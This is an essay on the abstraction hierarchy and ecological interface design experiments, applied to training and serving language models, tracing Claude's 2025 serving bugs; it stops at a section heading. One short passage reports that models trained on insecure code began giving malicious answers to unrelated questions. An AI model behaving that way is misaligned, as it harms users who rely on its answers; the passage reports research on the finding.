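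## Experiments that gave operators information about functions

Information about the upper levels of the abstraction hierarchy might help operators with an unfamiliar fault, even if they don't naturally think in its levels. To test this, researchers have two groups run the same simulated plant. One group sees only component readings, and the other also sees functional information, such as the plant's mass and energy balances.

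*Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems* (Goodstein, 1985) describes an early experiment at Risø in the 1980s, which used a small simulator of a plant resembling a pressurised-water reactor. Experimenters could introduce faults, and users had to work out the state of the plant from displays of its mass and energy flows, which control rooms did not normally show. With training and practice, the users learned to look for this information and use it. The result shows that people can use functional information, but not that it helps them more than equipment readings.

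By 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen had developed ecological interface design, a method that puts the constraints from every level of the hierarchy on the screen. Its graphics let operators see whether a balance holds without doing the arithmetic. Their only experimental evidence for the method itself was an initial evaluation of one of its principles, and they called the support preliminary.

### Six months with a simulated plant

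The longest test used DURESS II, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. For six months, one group of participants ran it with an ecological display and another with a conventional piping and instrumentation diagram. They started the plant up, tuned it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that individuals differed substantially, but overall the group with the ecological display detected and compensated for faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

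These results favour the ecological display, but Hajdukiewicz and Vicente, in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, explain why studies of this type don't show that it helps with unfamiliar events in particular. One reason is that the same fault can be hard for one participant and trivial for another. DURESS II has two separate streams that can each feed either reservoir, so a participant using one stream may never notice a stuck valve in the other.

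The second difficulty is that the claim about the abstraction hierarchy is specifically about events nobody planned for, so showing that a display improves performance overall is not enough. Suppose people with display A need 10 minutes for an ordinary run and 15 when something unfamiliar happens, while people with display B need 7 and 12. Display B is better in both cases, but the unfamiliar event adds five minutes for both groups, so B gives no special protection against novelty. To show such protection, an experimenter has to measure the same thing in familiar and unfamiliar runs and find that novelty affects one group's performance less. Most earlier studies measured how accurately people diagnosed faults, which is hard to compare with a run that has no fault.

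### Changing how fast the plant responds

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente therefore disturbed DURESS II in the same way for every participant. They recruited 16 engineering students who had taken one to three courses in fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Eight used a physical display, a diagram of the pumps, valves and heaters with their readings. The other eight used a combined display, which added the functional information. Each student ran the plant for about 25 hours over 80 trials. In every trial they had to start it up, meet the demand for water from both reservoirs, and hold one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C for five continuous minutes.

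The plant behaved normally in the first 60 trials, apart from two early ones. In the last 20, the experimenters varied the time constants of all the components from trial to trial, multiplying them by factors between 0.1 and 10. A time constant is the time a component takes to complete about 63% of a change. The heaters' normal time constant was 15 seconds, so their slowest was 150 seconds. A student who turned up a heater at its slowest setting and waited the usual 15 seconds would have got less than a tenth of the extra heat. If the student then turned it up again, the water would later become too hot.

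The table shows how much longer the students took in the disturbed trials than in normal ones.

| Average increase in time | Physical display | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| To complete the whole task | 43% | 24% |
| To bring all flows and temperatures to their targets for the first time | 99% | 93% |
| To settle down after first reaching the targets | 112% | 58% |

The difference in completion time was statistically significant. The students with the combined display were also faster in normal trials, so they almost certainly lost less time in minutes as well as in percentage terms. They had little advantage in reaching the targets but a large one in staying there, which is where one would expect an energy balance to help. When a heater responds slowly, the water may be at exactly 40°C while the heat going in is still rising. The energy balance shows that the temperature is about to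 climb, whereas a thermometer shows the change only after it happens. In normal trials, however, the students with the combined display overshot their targets by more than the others did.

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente also tried to find out which level the students were controlling. Somebody who works from the balances should produce similar flows of mass and energy in every trial, while varying the valve and heater settings to suit the conditions. Somebody who has memorised a set of settings should keep those similar and let the flows vary. In the disturbed trials, six of the eight students with the combined display had more consistent flows than the median, against two of the eight with the physical display. For the component settings, these counts were reversed. The theory predicts this pattern, but with such small groups it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

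The disturbance in this experiment was also quite different from a fault. A plant with slow heaters needs the same flows and heat to hold its temperature as one with fast heaters. Every balance still holds, and there is nothing to diagnose. After a few disturbed trials, the students must have learned to expect odd behaviour. So the experiment shows that functional information helps people adjust to a plant that responds differently, which is only part of dealing with an unanticipated event.

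### Licensed operators at a nuclear simulator

Students running two tanks of water work under very different conditions from control-room operators. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of six crews of licensed operators on a full-scope simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor. The crews came from a power station identical to the simulated one. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the turbine operator in each crew.

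Every crew used three types of display: a computer version of the station's original panels, an improved version with extra graphics and trend lines, and the ecological version. The alarms were the same in all three. With each type, the crew worked through one scenario that plant procedures could resolve and one that they could not. The researchers divided each scenario in two. In the first five to ten minutes, before any alarm sounded, operators could only monitor the plant and notice that something was wrong. They then had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the disturbance.

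Experts had written down the best course of action for each scenario beforehand. An expert watched the operators and gave them up to three points for each item. The researchers then adjusted the scores for the workload the operators reported.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage in one of the four conditions, the period before the first alarm in scenarios without a procedure. In the other three, the displays differed negligibly. Lau and colleagues had expected operators to do better with the ecological displays throughout the scenarios that required problem solving, so the result supports only part of their prediction.

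The part it supports is important because, before an alarm sounds, an operator can detect a problem only by noticing that normal-looking readings are inconsistent with each other, as in the earlier tank example. The advantage is more impressive because the operators had worked for years with conventional displays and had about seven hours of training with the new ones. But the second period included everything after the first alarm, so the study gives no evidence that the displays helped operators find the cause of a disturbance or choose a response once they knew about it.

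Six crews are too few to settle the matter, and the scoring has weaknesses. The experts had to know the best solution to an "unanticipated" event in advance, so an operator who found a different but sensible solution might have lost points. The expert who gave the points also watched the operators work, and so presumably knew which display they were using.

Lau and colleagues regarded an earlier study by Jamieson as the most realistic test before theirs. He had also used a full-scope simulator and professional operators, but in a petrochemical plant, and his results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. Evidence from outside such industries is thinner. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed more than two decades of applications in many domains, but an application can involve building a display without testing it. A later review of experiments, Bennett and Flach's *Ecological Interface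 Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential* (2019), found that ecological displays had significantly improved performance where physical laws govern the work, as in process control. Researchers had largely ignored work that depends on people's intentions, such as searching for information. These experiments are therefore little guide to settings like the intensive care unit, where priorities take the place of balances.

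### Better information or better graphics

Most of these experiments changed both the information people received and the way it was displayed. The combined display in DURESS II gave students information that the physical display lacked and presented it in carefully designed graphics. If the students did better, either the added information or the graphics could be the reason.

In the mass balance graphic, one scale shows the water flowing into a reservoir, another shows the water flowing out, and a line joins the two values. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and slants when they are not, so a student can compare them without reading either number. The energy balance graphic works in the same way.

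In a second experiment, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente tested how much the students relied on such graphics. The 16 participants were new, and all used the combined display. After 60 normal trials, the experimenters began to change the display but not the plant. For one group, they changed the scales of the balance graphics unpredictably from trial to trial. If the inflow scale runs to 20 and the outflow scale to 10, for example, a vertical line means that twice as much water is entering as leaving. For the other group, they changed the scales on the individual components by the same amount and left the balance graphics intact.

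Students with disturbed balance graphics took 33% longer than before, and their time to settle the plant increased by 228%. For students with disturbed component scales, the increases were 14% and 110%. The disturbed balance graphics still contained correct values, so the students using them lost no functional information, but they could no longer see at a glance whether a balance held. A large part of the combined display's benefit therefore seems to come from how it draws the balances.

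Most of the students had probably been reading the line as what Rasmussen calls a signal or a sign. Vicente and Rasmussen intended this, because perception is faster than calculation and leaves an operator free to think about something else. The delay does not prove that the students failed to understand the balances. A pilot who understands flight well would also fly less smoothly if the altimeter's scale changed on every trip.

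A cleaner comparison would test a display that shows the balances as graphics, one that shows the same balances as plain numbers, and one without balances. Ham and Yoon (2001) came closer to isolating the effect of the information. According to Lau and colleagues, Ham and Yoon tested the content of ecological displays with university students on a nuclear plant simulator, but not the whole approach, which typically relies on special graphics. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente include this study among those in which participants handled unfamiliar faults better with functional information. This suggests that the information has some value by itself, though probably less than with good graphics.

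A display of balances also needs good measurements, whatever its graphics. A faulty inflow meter produces one wrong number on a diagram of components, but it distorts both balance graphics on a combined display. An operator who doesn't know that both balances depend on the meter may think two things have gone wrong.

A simulation can report every flow in the plant, but a real plant has no meter on many of its pipes, and a designer may be tempted to calculate the missing values. If the display calculates a tank's outflow by subtracting the tank's gain from its inflow, the mass balance on the screen will look perfect however badly the tank leaks, because the calculation assumes the balance that the operator wants to check. Good results in a simulator therefore apply only to plants with enough independent measurements.

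### Understanding, or a better picture to read

The displays gave most participants a better picture of the plant, and some evidence suggests that a few also came to understand it better. In *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design*, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998) used the six-month experiment to examine participants' "deep knowledge", meaning their grasp of how the plant works rather than the steps they had learned for running it.

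The main method was the control recipe, a set of instructions for controlling the plant that participants wrote from time to time. In Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's version, the instructions had to be detailed enough for somebody who had never seen the process to control it as the writer did. A recipe of valve settings suggests that the writer has memorised a routine, while one with an instruction to adjust the heater until the energy going in equals the energy going out suggests that the writer is thinking about the energy balance.

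*Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) summarises the findings of the six-month study. Some participants organised their knowledge around functions and goals. Others learned only superficially from the ecological display and came to depend on it, because they did not actively reflect on what it showed. The participants had no initial training, so they had to discover for themselves how the plant worked, and the display did not ensure that they would.

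Recipes are an imperfect test of understanding. Borst and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, since people who write down a method afterwards may make it seem more orderly than it was. A recipe, like a think-aloud transcript, also leaves out whatever its writer cannot put into words. Some recipes are ambiguous. "Keep the line vertical" is good advice for anyone using the combined display, but a person can follow it without knowing that the line represents water.

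After the trials with changed time constants in Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's first experiment, five of the eight students with the physical display still described only one way of running the plant in their recipes. All eight with the combined display described at least two ways, and four of them gave separate instructions for normal, slow and fast conditions.

But two students with the physical display also adapted well, by using rules recorded in their recipes. They had discovered that they should set the first heater equal to the demand for water from the first reservoir, and the second heater to a third of the demand from the second. These rules follow from the energy balance. If the incoming water is at 10°C, the first reservoir has to warm it by 30 degrees and the second by 10, so each kilogram in the second needs a third as much heat.

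These two students had worked out a usable form of the energy balance without seeing it on a screen, but they may not have understood it. If the incoming water were at 15°C, following the same rules would still heat it by 30 and 10 degrees, and the reservoirs would settle at 45°C and 25°C. Only a student who knew where the rules came from, rather than having found them by trial and error, could correct them at once. The students never had to revise their rules for new target temperatures, because the targets stayed the same throughout the experiment.

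Removing a display tests more directly whether people understand the system or are only reading the picture. Borst and colleagues did this with 16 aerospace students learning a simplified form of air traffic control. All of them learned five standard ways to keep two aircraft apart, such as turning the slower one behind the faster. Half also trained with an ecological display, which marked the combinations of speed and heading that would bring an aircraft too close to another. On the second day the researchers removed this display. After some more practice, both groups handled five short scenarios with an ordinary radar picture while thinking aloud. Each scenario contained a third aircraft, which made the standard solution wrong in two of the five.

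The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, which left seven students in each. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately or how quickly they resolved conflicts. In one of the two scenarios where the standard solution was wrong, three of the seven students trained without the ecological display chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven trained with it, but these numbers are too small to prove anything. The routes differed more clearly, with the students who had trained with the display sending aircraft on significantly shorter detours in four of the five scenarios.

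Those students also seemed to think about the task differently. In 11 of their 35 trials, they began by weighing possible solutions against wider goals, such as getting each aircraft to its exit point without causing a new conflict, compared with 4 of 35 in the other group. Borst and colleagues conclude that the display changed how the students approached the problem, even after it was removed. They could not rule out that losing a familiar display had confused the students and made them deliberate more. The experiment lasted two half-day sessions, so it cannot show whether the difference would have lasted through months of ordinary work.

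## What the levels would be for training and serving a machine-learning model

Most of the evidence for the abstraction hierarchy comes from plants in which something physical flows, but Rasmussen wrote in his 1979 report that he had derived the levels from work on electronic data processing. If so, they should suit computers at least as well as boilers. He also remarked that in information systems the functional purpose connects directly to the abstract function. For example, the purpose of a payroll program is to turn hours and rates of pay into wages, which is already a rule about information that a programmer can write down and check the program against.

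Machine learning is useful where nobody can write the rule. A language model, for example, produces text in reply to text, and no engineer can state in advance the right reply to every question. Developers instead give the model billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a second program that adjusts them until the output resembles a large collection of examples. This program reduces a measure of error that the developers chose, but a small error on the examples doesn't guarantee good replies. A trained model therefore has a gap between purpose and abstract function, where Rasmussen saw a direct connection.

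### Earlier ways of dividing AI into levels

Serb and Prodromakis (2019), in *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence*, divided AI systems into five layers. From bottom to top, these are a physical layer of moving electrons, a functional layer of logic gates and artificial neurons, a computational layer of neural networks, a semantic layer in which the system handles symbols, and an agency layer that produces behaviour. Each layer uses the output of the one below it, so circuits turn waveforms into numbers, and networks turn numbers into representations of things.

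The links in this scheme follow a signal up through the layers. Each layer is there because the layer above needs its output, and the chain stops at behaviour without reaching what anybody wants the behaviour for. Serb and Prodromakis also emphasise what a higher layer leaves out. A full model of one transistor can have more than 300 parameters, but an engineer designing with a finished logic gate needs only a truth table and a list of delays. Rasmussen cared more about what a higher level adds, so the two schemes treat energy differently. Serb and Prodromakis describe power consumption as a concern on every layer, while Rasmussen put the energy balance at one level, abstract function.

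Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) uses an older scheme, proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr, that comes closer to means and ends. Marr's computational level states a system's goal in mathematical terms, the algorithmic level gives the procedure, and the implementation level covers the software or physical matter that carries it out. One of the paper's examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its procedure, Q-learning, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and its implementation includes a neural network and a store of past experience. The procedure serves the goal and the implementation runs the procedure, so the "how" and "why" questions work here too.

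Hamrick and Mohamed hoped the levels would help researchers stop misunderstanding each other. For example, a critic who complains that DQN doesn't know what a ball is might mean that its goal should include finding objects, or that its network represents images badly, and the two complaints need different answers.

Marr's levels are coarser than Rasmussen's. The top level combines functional purpose with abstract function, and the bottom level combines software, chips and layout. Marr's levels also depend on which part of the system is being analysed. The neural network is part of DQN's implementation, but when Hamrick and Mohamed analyse such a network by itself, it has its own goal, algorithm and implementation, with chips at the bottom. In Rasmussen's scheme, choosing a component is separate from changing level. Hamrick and Mohamed acknowledge that Marr's levels omit a system's social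 setting, and that one researcher wanted to add learning as another level.

A scheme with only one level for both the goal and its mathematics makes it easy to miss the difference between a language model's purpose and what its training minimises. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Ku, Campbell and colleagues also use Marr's scheme. They point out that developers understand the training objective well because they wrote it, but do not specify the algorithms, which emerge from training. The main objective, predicting the next piece of text, also affects how models handle other tasks. A person who asks a model for a count wants the right number, however common that number is in text. But when researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more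 common in ordinary text.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the abilities of language models into perception, representation, abstraction and application. These abilities range from picking a quantity out of a passage to coordinating with other agents. Most of them would fit within a single level of Rasmussen's hierarchy, generalised function.

Researchers have also applied work domain analysis to AI, mostly to the settings where people use it. Figueiredo (2025), in *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, drew on 23 participants, including parents and teachers, to study how Brazilian children aged 9 to 11 use assistants such as Siri. The study's five means-ends levels run from goals down to resources, and the assistant's functions are school, discovery and entertainment. The analysis leaves out the assistant's internal workings.

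Other analyses describe hypothetical systems. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022) concerns a combat aircraft controlled by an artificial general intelligence. *When tomorrow comes*, by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, sorts the risks of such an aircraft into five groups, one of which concerns the alignment of its goals. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) built an abstraction hierarchy for MILTON, a system that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. They used it to draw networks of tasks and actors, and found 363 risks by breaking the links between them. A hierarchy for the roads would not help an engineer whose training run has gone wrong, because it describes what the AI manages rather than the machines and software that produced it.

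### Two hierarchies with the weights in common

Training a model and serving it are separate jobs, often done on different machines, so each needs its own hierarchy. Training sets the model's weights. In the longest stage, pre-training, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The software measures the error and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Later stages train the model on examples of good answers, or give its answers a score, called a reward, and make high-scoring answers more likely. Serving loads the trained weights onto chips and uses them to answer requests, so the product of the training system becomes part of the serving system.

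The table is an illustration, and an analyst with a particular system to describe would fill it in differently.

| Level | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Weights that produce the intended behaviour and keep within its limits, at an acceptable cost | Useful and prompt replies, within the same limits on behaviour |
| Abstract function | Information flowing from data to weights; prediction error; probabilities that sum to one; budgets of computation and memory | Information flowing from request to reply; probabilities that sum to one; budgets of computation, memory and time |
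| Generalised function | Mixing data, estimating gradients, optimising, scoring answers | Routing requests, batching them, sampling tokens, filtering replies |
| Physical function | The particular code, compilers, number formats, chips and network links | The same kinds of item, though often different ones |
| Physical form | Racks, the location of machines, the layout of data in memory | Racks, the distance to users, the layout of weights in memory |

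Technical reports seldom state a model's full purpose. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, gives scores for versions of its chat model on open questions, writing and riddles. Such scores are proxies for what the developers want and can measure only part of it.

At the level of abstract function, a language model assigns every possible next token a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. Making one token more likely therefore makes others less likely, just as water that goes to one tank cannot go to another. The prediction error for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half has an error of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth has an error of 3 bits.

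*Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, requires this error to stay below 1.05 bits per byte on unseen text. Contestants then try to reduce, for example, the number of arithmetic operations per token, using at most 50.3 million weights and 44 gibibytes of memory. The benchmark counts operations because the count does not depend on the hardware or the speed of the code, and this independence makes it suitable for the level of abstract function.

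The software scales a model's next-token probabilities so that they sum to one, but nothing enforces this rule for probabilities that the model writes in its answers. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4 how likely various logically related events were, and the answers systematically broke the rules of probability. The flow of information is even harder to use as a check. Weights cannot contain facts that never entered through the data, the code or the reward, but this only sets an upper limit on what they contain, and no instrument measures how much information a batch of text has added.

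*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives a good example of data mixing, which is a generalised function. Its model has a billion weights and was trained on 50 billion tokens, of which 60% came from the web, 20% from mathematics, 7% from Wikipedia, 5% from scientific papers and the rest from other sources. The optimiser was AdamW, a widely used method for deciding how far to move each weight, but another optimiser could perform the same function. The Index developers used reward scoring before training began, to help choose a small, varied set of examples from more than ten million pairs of instructions and responses.

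The functions in serving are different. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) tests whether AI agents can speed up the software that trains and serves models, including the large language models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Long requests strain prefill, in which the software processes the user's text; decoding, in which it produces the reply one token at a time; and the cache that saves intermediate results for each conversation.

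The budgets at the level above explain why servers batch requests. Ten billion weights at two bytes each take up 20 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of them to produce one token. At 3 terabytes a second, that takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.05 milliseconds, at two operations per weight and 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A chip that served one user at a time would therefore wait for memory more than 99% of the time. If it handles 50 requests together, it reads the weights once for all of them and produces nearly 50 times as many tokens, although some requests have to wait for a place in the batch.

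Technical reports give the most detail about physical function. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names Nvidia's B300 chip and measures its speed in BF16, a 16-bit number format. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes later-stage training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. The upper rows of the table could be identical for both. But different chips and number formats round numbers differently, and people who move a model from one to another need to know that.

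Memory layout belongs to the level of physical form. *Auto-Research Arena* counts the memory that a program has allocated, which can be less than the software has reserved on the chip. One reason for the difference is that free memory can be scattered in small pieces, so a program may run out of space even when its total memory use is within budget.

The two hierarchies are also less separate than the table suggests. In reinforcement learning, the current version of the model generates answers, called rollouts, which is a serving job, and training then adjusts the weights according to the answers' rewards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the speed of reinforcement learning can depend on the supply of finished rollouts, and *RSIBench-Infra* counts both the rollouts and the copying of new weights as part of a training step. Serving and training are therefore each a means to the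 other, which is the kind of loop that Lind said a strict hierarchy cannot represent.

### From a correct answer to a rack of chips

A means-ends chain through the training hierarchy could start with the purpose of answering factual questions correctly. The means, at the level of abstract function, is reducing prediction error on a large body of mostly accurate text.

For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the error would rise if the weight increased, and the optimiser uses this to move the weight in the direction that reduces the error. An estimate from one passage of text would be erratic, so the software averages over a batch of many passages. Estimating the gradient is a generalised function, and its description is the same for one chip or a thousand.

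Suppose a thousand chips share each batch of 4 million tokens, about 4,000 tokens per chip. They have to combine their gradients over network links before the optimiser can update the weights. At two bytes per weight, the gradient for 10 billion weights is 20 gigabytes, and under a common method of summing gradients, each chip sends about twice that in every step. This takes 0.8 seconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second. The chips, the links and their speeds belong to the level of physical function.

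Physical form determines whether the delay matters. Chips in the same machine usually have much faster links to each other than to the outside. If the eight chips in each machine first combine their results among themselves, each chip has to send only about 5 gigabytes out of the machine, which takes 0.1 seconds. An engineer could not work this out from an inventory of chips and links without also knowing which chips share a machine.

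Each level in the chain is the reason for the one below it. The eight chips share a machine so that they can add their gradients together quickly, training uses the gradients to reduce the prediction error, and a smaller error is supposed to bring more correct answers. The last reason is the weakest, because text that is easy to predict can still be false.

Faults also affect the higher levels in different ways. A slow link delays every step but doesn't change the final weights, so it affects the purpose only by making training slower and more expensive. A chip that sends wrong numbers can move the weights in the wrong direction without delaying any step.

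### Checking a training run against its budget

Computation comes closest to the mass balance of the water tank. The number of operations that a training run needs is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out the gradient takes about four more operations.

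Training a model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 operations. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform 4 × 10^17 a second in total, so they should finish in 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours. If the run takes 60 hours, each chip has averaged only about 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second, about 30% below the expected rate. This can happen while every chip is running and no alarm has gone off, as with the tank that was losing 2 kilograms a second.

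The expected rate is realistic. *InfraRSI* (2026), which is also about improving training software automatically, gives the peak of Nvidia's Hopper chips as 989.5 × 10^12 operations a second, so 4 × 10^14 is about 40% of the peak. Engineers call this percentage the model FLOPs utilisation (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and calculate it as

utilisation = F / (n × P × t)

where F is the number of operations in one training step, n is the number of chips, P is the peak rate of one chip and t is the time the step takes.

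The percentage can be a misleading way to compare different chips. Beam's developers reached a utilisation of 21%, which looks poor next to 40%. But they took the B300's peak to be 2,250 × 10^12 operations a second, so each of their chips performed about 4.7 × 10^14, more than each Hopper chip in the example.

A second measurement, the time per step, narrows down where the missing 30% went. With 4 million tokens in a batch, the run has 250,000 steps, and each should take 0.6 seconds. If the log shows a typical step takes 0.86 seconds, something slows every step, such as a bad network link or a single slow chip that the other 999 have to wait for. If a typical step takes 0.6 seconds, the missing 18 hours passed between steps, or the chips spent them repeating work after a crash.

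Restarts can take up a lot of time. Beam's utilisation was 21% in steady running but averaged 18% over all the steps, because the chips ran more slowly while warming up after a restart. The same relative slowdown would lengthen the 42-hour run to about 49 hours, leaving 11 hours unexplained. *InfraRSI* measures only updates 11 to 30, after the warm-up. That works for comparing two versions of the software, but it would miss any restart on the second day.

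The count of operations may itself be wrong. Beam's developers leave out the core of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another and accounts for about 2% of the operations in pre-training. The error can be larger for models that use only some of their weights for each token, because N has to be the number of weights used per token. If an engineer enters 10 billion for a model that uses 7 billion, the engineer will expect the run to take 42 hours when it should take about 29. A run at 70% of the proper rate would then finish on schedule.

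For comparison with a real model, *mSFT* (2026) lists how many operations went into training OLMo 2, a family of openly published language models. Pre-training the version with 32 billion weights on 6.06 trillion tokens took 1.16 × 10^24 operations. The formula gives the same figure, but this doesn't independently confirm it, because OLMo 2's developers used the formula to calculate theirs. The thousand chips in the example would need about 34 days to do this pre-training.

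People outside a company can repeat the check only if the developer publishes enough information. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, includes criteria for the amount of computation, the duration, and the type and number of chips. A developer who names the type of chip without the number gets no credit for disclosing the hardware, which seems right because the rate per chip cannot be calculated without the number. Even a full set of figures can mislead, because the published duration may include testing after training ended, which would make the chips look slower than they were.

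### Entries that could go elsewhere

The data flow through the system like the water in the plant, and are not equipment. Unlike water that has left the tank, though, the text still affects the weights after somebody deletes the files. Data also belong at several levels. The files are physical, the share of mathematics in them belongs to the process of mixing, and the regularities in the text are the information that flows to the weights. Examples of good answers also partly define the functional purpose, because they may be the most detailed description anyone has written of how the model should behave.

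The Index developers also used data as a control. When the chat model did badly on a type of instruction, they wrote new examples of that type, much as an operator opens a valve. An analyst should probably list the data at each of these levels, as with the reservoir in the water plant. If the hierarchy includes only the files, the data will seem fine whenever the files are intact, even if the mix is wrong.

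The reward for a chat model belongs below the top level because it is a means. If the reward went up and the answers got worse, the developers would change the reward. Putting the reward at the top would do little harm for DQN, because a high score in an Atari game is more or less what its developers wanted. The amount of reward fits abstract function, as the quantity that training is meant to increase, and scoring fits generalised function. The code or the second model that computes the score belongs to physical function. In *RSIBench-Infra*'s training tasks, for example, a program on an ordinary processor constructs the reward, while the calculations on the model run elsewhere. Separating these entries lets an engineer check whether the code computes the score correctly, and then whether correct scores are higher for the answers that people want.

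A different problem is whether to include people in the hierarchy. Operators, who watch the training run and restart it when it fails, can stay outside it, as they did for the water plant. Labellers, who write examples of good answers or say which of two answers is better, are more like a source of supply. Leaving them out would hide, for instance, a badly worded instruction that led all of them to prefer long answers. So it seems sensible to include labelling as a generalised function and the labellers as one means of performing it. This moves the method towards the kind of work Ham thought his version was unsuitable for, since no equation predicts what a labeller will prefer.

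The line between operator and equipment is also moving. *InfraRSI* and *RSIBench-Infra* both deal with automated changes to training software, which engineers used to make. A system that makes these changes is outside the hierarchy when it acts as an operator, but the code it writes becomes part of physical function. Faster code is useful only if it still computes nearly the same numbers, so *InfraRSI* includes an independent audit and a study of numerical tolerances as well as measurements of speed.

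The most serious difficulty is that no conservation law covers good behaviour. When a model starts to give worse medical advice, no other quantity has to rise by the same amount. The second level's later name, values and priority measures, fits the model's behaviour better than balances do, because developers have to weigh helpfulness against caution.

The quantities that do balance can be almost unrelated to the model's behaviour. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the stage in which it learned from examples of instructions and answers took 1.24 × 10^20 operations, about 1/9,400 of the number used in pre-training. Skipping that stage would have changed the total by about 0.01%, too little for any check on a computation budget to detect, but the model would have missed about 866,000 examples of how to answer.

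Prediction error is closer to behaviour, but an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the error rises by 5 bits on one token in a thousand, and all of those tokens are in answers about drug doses. The average rises by 0.005 bits, and ordinary variation between batches could easily hide that increase.

Engineers can write down constraints for the chips and the flow of tokens, and display them as Vicente and Rasmussen proposed. For the model's behaviour, they mostly have tests that check its answers to particular questions. Like the nuclear designers' scenarios, these tests cover only what someone anticipated, so a model can pass all of them and still fail on a question nobody thought to ask.

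## Tracing two machine-learning faults through the levels

In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's engineers could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and they began investigating only when the complaints became more frequent. By mid-September they had found three bugs, all in the systems that served the models rather than in the models' weights (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

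Earlier that year, researchers had found the opposite kind of fault. After they trained several models on examples of insecure code, some of the models' answers to unrelated questions became malicious, although the training software had worked as intended. Engineers could explain the bugs in Claude by asking what each part of the serving system was for, but that question is much harder to answer about a model's weights.

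### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's three bugs overlapped:

- From 5 August, the software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it worse, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- On 25 August, engineers deployed a wrong setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Some models then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
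- On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), engineers deployed new code for sampling, the step that chooses each token. The new code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip.

The sampling bug certainly affected Haiku 3.5, and engineers withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. They later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and withdrew the code there on 12 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, first mentions Opus 3 on that date. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too, as a precaution. An earlier notice, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, gave 26 August to 5 September as the dates of what appears to be the same bug. Anthropic published percentages for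 the routing error but not for the sampling bug, so nobody outside the company can say how many answers that bug spoiled.

### From a missing word to a number format

After Claude's software calculates the probabilities for the next token, it keeps only the most likely tokens, typically up to a combined probability of 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random. The engineers used a fast operation called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens. This operation may make small mistakes among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter, but a bug sometimes made it leave out the most likely token.

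Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.99, the software should keep the first four. If it loses the first token, the most likely token can't appear, and the other four probabilities add up to 0.40. The software then scales them up to sum to one, which raises the second token's probability from 0.25 to 0.625.

The scaled probabilities still sum to one, so an engineer who checked only that rule would find nothing wrong. A better check is to add up the original probabilities of the tokens the software kept. That sum should be at least 0.99, but here it is 0.40.

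An earlier workaround had hidden the bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version of the software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. The software should always choose the most likely token at that setting, so they added the workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to a mismatch between number formats.

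Claude's software calculated the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Operations could then round the same probability differently and identify different tokens as the most likely. For example, bf16 rounds 0.4005 to about 0.4004. If one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.4005 in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4005, the most likely token is discarded.

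The engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch. They then removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed. But the workaround had also been masking the bug in approximate top-k, which began to affect users.

### What misled the engineers, and what settled it

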